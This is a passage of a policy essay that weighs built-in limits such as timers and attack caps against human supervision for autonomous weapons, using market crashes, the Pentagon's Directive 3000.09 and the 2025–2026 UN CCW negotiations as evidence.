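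Nobody has published measurements of many autonomous weapons failing together, but financial markets have had comparable failures. On 6 May 2010, during the Flash Crash, the price of a widely traded US share-index future was falling faster than people could follow. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

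Nobody had to understand the crash to stop that fall. US regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. Such a limit therefore removes the "understand" and "decide" steps from the supervision delay. However, a single recovery after a pause doesn't prove that the pause caused it. The pause also covered only that market, and many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes.

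On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, began sending unintended orders to the stock market. The firm had no working automatic stop, so the orders continued while staff looked for the fault. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, found in 2013 that senior staff had seen the unwanted positions building up. The firm had set a $2 million limit for the account concerned, but hadn't connected it to anything that would stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the losses worse. An enforced limit would probably have prevented most of the losses.

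Knight's case supports automatic limits on weapons that can attack many times. But with a single switch to cut the firm off from the market, the same staff could have stopped the losses before they found the cause, so the case doesn't show that watching is useless.

Market examples overstate how well limits would work in war. Exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades from the Flash Crash, but deaths are irreversible. More seriously, a computer can check a collapsing price or a growing debt against a threshold, but a drone that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may record a successful attack on a valid target. A cap on attacks would still stop it from attacking many more buses, but no threshold would reveal that the first attack was wrong.

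### Civilians who arrive after activation

Suppose that officers survey the farmland at 9.00, find no civilians and activate the drone for two hours. At 9.40 a column of families on tractors, fleeing a bombardment, turns onto a road inside the area and passes a parked enemy armoured vehicle. The drone finds the vehicle. None of the drone's limits blocks the attack, because it is inside its boundary, has 80 minutes left and hasn't attacked anything yet, all its sensors work, and the target fits the description.

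Limits can still make this situation less likely. If groups of civilians enter at random at an average rate, the chance that at least one group enters while the weapon is active is

1 − e^(−rate × duration)

If a group comes on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one comes within two hours is about 18 per cent. The table compares shorter durations with a watcher who notices half of the groups and stops the weapon in time.

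| Arrangement | Chance that civilians enter and nobody stops the weapon |
|---|---|
| Two hours, no watcher | 18% |
| Two hours, with the watcher | 9% |
| One hour, no watcher | 10% |
| One hour, with the watcher | 5% |
| Fifteen minutes, no watcher | 2.5% |

With these invented numbers, halving the duration protects civilians about as well as the watcher does, but it also halves the army's searching time. If the army activates eight drones in turn for 15 minutes each, it regains the full two hours of searching, and the risk returns to 18 per cent unless somebody looks at the area again before each activation.

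It is unclear whether a real watcher would notice half the groups. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes an encouraging civilian case. A driver sees a group of preschool children approaching, pauses her car's automatic parking and lets it continue once they have passed. Herrmann wants designers to make such interventions possible without requiring people to monitor a machine constantly.

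The driver has several advantages over the drone's supervisor. She can see the whole scene, the car is moving slowly, and she loses nothing by waiting. If the drone searches 100 square kilometres and its camera shows one square kilometre at a time, its supervisor sees 1 per cent of the area at any moment. He may not see the tractors until the camera turns to the armoured vehicle beside them. He may have time to stop the drone if it then takes 30 seconds to aim and fire, but probably not if it takes three.

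Somebody watching the road might do better than somebody watching the drone. A sentry or a second drone could report the column while it was still a kilometre away, and anyone with a working link could then put the first drone on hold. The soldiers around a fenced minefield have a similar task. An automatic sensor could also raise the alarm if it only had to detect that something had entered. But the enemy's armoured vehicles use the same road, so a sensor that put the drone on hold for every arrival would also protect the drone's targets. A person, or software about as good as one, has to tell the column from the armoured vehicles.

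Herrmann's interventions also end automatically after a set time or event, so users don't have to remember to restore normal operation. This is convenient for a parked car, but it is dangerous for a weapon because if a ten-minute hold expired while the families were still on the road, the drone could attack without anyone having decided that it should. The Patriot launchers similarly fired once someone made them ready. A hold on a weapon should last until a person lifts it or the weapon reaches its time limit.

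If the drone has no communications link, its users cannot supervise it or intervene once it is in the air. They can instead shorten its search, close the road while it is active, or choose another weapon. They can close the road only if they control it, and the families using it may have no other way out.

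## What governments require and what they have refused to require

Governments that own autonomous weapons have to decide how far to rely on built-in limits and how far on people who can step in. Their rules show what they think their own forces can manage, and negotiating records show what they refuse to promise. Neither source is neutral, because a government that wants to keep a weapon has a reason to call a restriction impossible, and one without the weapon gives up nothing by demanding the restriction.

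### The Pentagon's rule for its own weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The directive doesn't fix a level, and an officer can exercise that judgment before the weapon does anything. For example, an officer who decides that the sea is clear enough to put a ship's gun in automatic mode has exercised judgment, even if he never touches the panel again.

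The directive therefore doesn't require anyone to watch every autonomous weapon. It does define *operator-supervised* weapons as autonomous weapons designed so that an operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon fails. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, later developed a similar idea in his work on damage potential. The directive doesn't specify a number of attacks or seconds, so officials have to decide how much damage is acceptable.

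The category mainly affects who has to approve a weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the review for an urgent military need. An operator-supervised weapon can skip the review if it attacks only objects and defends a crewed base or vehicle against "time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, more missiles arrive at once than the defenders can handle one by one. The 2023 revision added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

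The Phalanx fits this exemption. Like Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for defensive weapons, the exemption oddly relies on a supervisor in exactly the attacks that leave him the least time. The condition that the weapon attacks only objects probably protects people better, but it depends on correct identification, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado killed two airmen when they meant to attack an object.

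The directive also relies on limits built into the weapon, which must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A munition without a data link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

Both responses depend on the weapon detecting that something is wrong. A drone can detect that its time has run out or that it has left its area. But the drone that finds an armoured vehicle next to families on tractors is still inside its area with 80 minutes left, so this requirement wouldn't make it stop or refer the decision to a person.

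In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. That deadline passed in September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. That same month, American diplomats at the United Nations gave a more recent account of what their government considers feasible.

### What "and/or" concedes

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the protocol on mines. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). If a duty is missing from an agreed text, we can infer that at least one state objected, but not that most states thought the duty impossible.

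From 2024 to 2026 a group of experts from these governments, the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), drafted elements of a possible agreement. One clause in its *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, would have states ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner", carry mechanisms to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves, or both.

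Because the clause uses "and/or", an army can comply by making sure somebody can switch the weapon off in time, by fitting a mechanism that ends the danger automatically, or by doing both. Suppose it launches a munition that has a timer to shut it down after nine hours but no data link. In the seventh hour the enemy drives a radar into a hospital yard, and the munition attacks it there. Nobody could have called off the attack, but the army has followed the clause because the munition had a working timer. If the clause used "and" instead, this munition would not comply.

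The draft thus accepts a timer in place of a person with an off switch, although a timer can't react to new information. The off-switch option doesn't require continuous supervision either, because a weapon can have a working switch and nobody watching it. The draft doesn't define "timely", so it is unclear whether someone must be able to stop the weapon before its first wrong attack or only after several. The clause also uses "should", which makes it a recommendation.

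Other clauses might still rule the munition out. The draft would prohibit using a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also calls on states to restrict the weapon's targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and to ensure that it can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention. Most of these measures take effect before activation. An army might satisfy all of them without a data link if the munition searched an empty stretch of sea for nine hours, but it would have much more trouble doing so if the munition searched over a town.

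The deactivation clause had changed by the group's last session, which opened on 31 August 2026. In its statement to the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" the weapon among the measures worth keeping. The delegate of the United Arab Emirates also described a clause that let people deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner. Neither mentioned self-destruction or the phrase "and/or".

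The United Nations (2026) transcribed the delegate's remarks with speech-recognition software and doesn't treat the transcript as an official record, so individual words may be wrong. According to the transcript, the United States and China both wanted to weaken the clause. The American delegate objected to "timely" because humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on weapons. China's delegate pointed out that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when they lose their connection.

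| Version of the clause | Could a weapon with a nine-hour timer and no link comply? |
|---|---|
| December 2025 draft: timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism | Yes |
| Draft of early September 2026: timely deactivation or neutralisation | Only if stopping after nine hours counts as timely |
| American proposal: deactivation or neutralisation, to the extent feasible, once the weapon no longer serves its military purpose | Yes, if nothing more was feasible |
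| Chinese proposal: deactivation and self-destruction capabilities, built in "as needed" | Yes, if its developers thought a timer was enough |

The American version would do little to protect the hospital. The radar is still a military target when it reaches the yard, so the munition still serves the purpose the army activated it for. But the United States also proposed a separate clause on feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. This clause would cover the hospital and is close to a duty to supervise, but it applies only where supervision is feasible.

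The American delegate said that three things are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's expected effects, and measures to limit harm to civilians. Deactivating a weapon or intervening in its operation, the delegate said, is "at times not feasible". The United States was stricter about limiting a weapon's effects. It criticised a draft that said only that people "can" limit them, arguing that the law requires people to do so where necessary.

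This ranking makes sense for a gun that has to fire within seconds, but it is too convenient for an army that could have bought a data link and chose not to. The proposed wording doesn't make clear whether feasibility depends on the weapon the army has or on one it could have had.

### What the group adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Neither the group chair's summary the following week nor Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) quotes the deactivation clause, so they don't show whether the American or Chinese changes succeeded, or whether "and/or" came back.

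According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethical considerations, to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The loss of predictability matters because supervision works best on predictable weapons. Some of the idea survived. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that the agreed measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. This requirement doesn't fully replace the missing word, because a crew could understand that a weapon will attack anything that resembles a radar and still be unable to predict which radar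 it will attack or when.

Several states had warned against further cuts. In another United Nations transcript, from 3 September, Switzerland called the chair's revised draft a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward, and Brazil said that diluting it further would be untenable. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, to a text that had taken three years to write.

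The group also settled which weapons its description covers. The chair explained before adoption that the description depends on what a weapon can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A ship's gun with an automatic mode therefore still counts when an officer is watching it. The chair also distinguished between a particular formation that personnel have identified and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon sent to search for any target in a category counts as autonomous, which fits the distinction between a Harpy and a missile locked on to a chosen tank.

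### "Throughout the operation of the system"

The most direct argument about supervision took place on 1 September, over a sentence that Ireland had proposed. The sentence would require people to judge whether the use of an autonomous weapon complies with the law, and to remain able to act on that judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

Singapore's delegate replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which he said contradicts the notion of autonomy and is "impossible to operationalise". He gave the example of air defence, where a person is unlikely to have the cognitive capacity to intervene meaningfully if threats approach within seconds.

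The timing model supports his argument for a gun that fires within seconds, but not for every weapon. Singapore's example is a good reason to exempt some air defence systems, as the Pentagon's directive does in its own way, but not to drop the requirement for weapons that circle for hours.

Finland shared the concerns of Singapore and Germany and wanted to delete the words "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack. The sentence could still apply until that point. The delegate added that an autonomous weapon's onboard intelligence can abort the attack at any time. That doesn't help if the weapon has misidentified its target.

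Norway defended the sentence, which it read to mean that if the law requires a person to make a judgement at some point, that person must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point. Norway offered its own version, which expressly didn't require constant direct human control but covered cases where "changing circumstances" call for a new assessment. Its delegate argued that a judgement made before activation is sometimes, but not always, enough, because Article 57 requires constant care.

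Pakistan supported Ireland's wording and was willing to consider Norway's. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. If care were enough, a commander who had been diligent before launch would have met his duty even if nobody could intervene afterwards.

Norway's reading works well for the radar in the hospital yard. If headquarters learns in the seventh hour that the radar has moved, it must reconsider the attack and be able to call it off. A Harpy without a link would not meet this requirement, but a munition with a reliable link could, even if nobody had watched its video for the previous six hours, as long as the news reached someone who could send the order to abort.

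The reading works less well for the ship's gun. The officer can make one judgement before he switches the gun to automatic and another when he hears that an airliner is coming, but nobody can make a third in the last two seconds. Norway would have to accept either that the law doesn't require a new judgement in those seconds or that it forbids using the gun in automatic mode, and its delegate didn't say which. So the disagreement is partly about when the law requires a new judgement, and Ireland's sentence doesn't settle that.

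Sri Lanka came closest to demanding continuous supervision. Its delegate opposed any mention of "indirect" control because this would allow attacks without active real-time human supervision. The delegate also argued that letting algorithms operate without continuous oversight undermines the rules on distinction and precaution. But Sri Lanka acknowledged the practicalities of operations and welcomed proposals for a compromise.

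Other sympathetic states asked for less. Denmark found Ireland's proposal "particularly promising" but didn't think the law necessarily requires constant direct control. Ecuador saw merit in the proposal and insisted that an assessment before the attack can't be enough, but it understood the text not to imply direct and constant control. Most of those who defended the sentence that day wanted somebody to be able to intervene. These positions are fairly strong evidence that supporters of human control don't generally want somebody to watch every weapon all the time.

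The term "constant direct control" also blurs the difference between direct control and supervision. A state could reject constant direct control for every autonomous weapon and still require continuous supervision for some. Israel was clearer than most states. It wanted wording that didn't imply "continuous human supervision", and it listed design, operating parameters, mission planning and activation as other ways to exercise judgement.

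On 4 September, shortly before the group adopted its report, Turkey's delegate gave a similar interpretation. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate said the references to control and human judgement "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also understood them to create no legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law.

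No other delegation responded when the chair invited further comments. Their silence proves little, because Turkey was stating its own understanding and many delegations had already agreed on this point. Turkey's statement can't remove a duty that other states find in Article 57, but it shows that Turkey would join the consensus only on the understanding that the report created no new duty of this kind.

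### Who or what exercises the control

Delegates also spent much of 1 September discussing the word order of "human judgement and control", the phrase used in earlier drafts. The chair suggested "control and human judgement", and both he and Turkey's delegate used this order when they described the agreed elements.

Israel liked the change because the old word order might suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. Pakistan disliked it because, if only the judgement is human, the control might come from a machine. A monitor that keeps a drone inside its boundary is an example of such control. Pakistan could answer that people chose the boundary, but if the monitor fails in the air, it matters a great deal whether a person can still take over.

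The United Kingdom supported the new order and argued that "human mechanisms of control" are only one part of a wider set. Some controls apply to the weapon and others to the manner and environment of its use, and human judgement determines how to apply them. This resembles the division Boulanin and colleagues use. It is a sensible description of how armed forces work, but it doesn't settle whether a commander may launch a weapon that nobody can recall.

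China called human control a core element and preferred the old order, but it supported keeping a sentence that ruled out constant control. Its delegate worried that forbidding a weapon to change its own mission parameters might amount to constant human control. China also wanted to remove limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation and keep only the limit on types of target, because different battles may call for different ways of complying with the law. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes China's approach as a "rhetorical commitment to human control" that leaves ample room for interpretation. The September transcript supports this, since China accepted the principle but resisted most of the measures that would have made it specific.

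Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting after the September session that human control is important for complying with the law, but that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Under this approach, a state could launch a V2U without a modem and count the choice of mission as human control. Nobody else could show that that state had broken a rule on supervision, because each state would write its own rules.

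The United States had raised a more reasonable objection in 2025. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States argued that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term that states interpreted differently and that humanitarian law didn't require. The dispute over Ireland's sentence suggests that the Americans were right about the ambiguity, since Singapore and Norway read the same words in nearly opposite ways. The United States wanted the group to describe specific measures instead, but these would solve the problem only if states had to adopt them.

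### Required measures or a menu

The ICRC wanted the draft's measures to be compulsory. Humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC's delegate agreed that the law doesn't necessarily demand direct control over the weapon itself. The ICRC would prohibit the weapons that are hardest to control and apply all of the measures to the rest, though the details would vary by case.

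This is less than the supervision that the ICRC has elsewhere called an absolute minimum, probably because the ICRC was defending a draft that other delegations wanted to weaken. Its delegate pointed out that parts of the draft already demanded very little. They required only that users *can* limit or deactivate a weapon, and they set no maximum area or duration.

In a working paper for the session, the ICRC (2026) also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to objects that are "military objectives by nature". A tank meets that definition, but a farmhouse that soldiers are using is a military objective only because of that use, and it may become a civilian object again when they leave. If a weapon attacks only tanks, there is less need for a person to watch for such changes. The restriction doesn't protect the people around the radar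 in the hospital yard, because a military radar is still a military objective by nature there.

Bangladesh and Belgium also wanted the measures to be obligations. Israel called them practical tools for use "where appropriate", Australia couldn't support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Canada didn't regard them as cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's compromise as "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That may be the best way to get 128 states to agree, but it leaves unclear whether an officer needs a working data link.

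The December draft included a cap on the number of engagements, and the chair's September suggestions left it out. Denmark welcomed the deletion, but Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for the cap to be restored. Norway said that limiting the number of attacks before someone has to reauthorise the weapon is a very practical way to keep the results in line with what the commander intended.

A weapon can count its own attacks without a radio link or an alert supervisor, so the usual objections to continuous supervision don't apply to a cap on attacks. In the earlier example of 20 faulty drones, a cap of one attack each reduced the wrong attacks from 60 to 20. A navy could reasonably object that a fixed cap might leave a ship defenceless against a saturation attack, but that objection doesn't apply to loitering drones. States that reject supervision because they think limits can replace it should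 accept at least this limit for such drones.

### Two more years without a decision on binding rules

By September it was also unclear whether states would negotiate binding rules at all. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign for a treaty, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. After the September session, Human Rights Watch put the number at 76, of which 70 were parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but it decides by consensus, so a majority isn't enough.

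The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

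States agreed on a two-year mandate. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". The United States had asked for a five-year mandate, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*. Germany's Foreign Office told the news site heise online, whose article Head Topics carried, that the government was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but might also support another mandate that could win consensus.

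The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and noted that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that delaying binding rules puts civilians at risk. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity. The month before, 163 states had called in a General Assembly committee for the negotiation of an instrument, and the ICRC told states that they must still find a way to act on that call.

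The support of 163 states for negotiating is weak evidence of their views on continuous supervision. Norway and Sri Lanka both want people to keep control of autonomous weapons, but they gave very different accounts of how much supervision that requires. Singapore and Finland objected to one sentence about intervention, which doesn't by itself show that they oppose a treaty.

The experts will start from the elements the group adopted in September, and they have until 2028. They could still write a rule that distinguishes a ship's gun that must fire within seconds from a munition that circles for hours. Until states adopt such a rule, each government will decide for itself whether a timer is enough or someone must be able to call off the attack.
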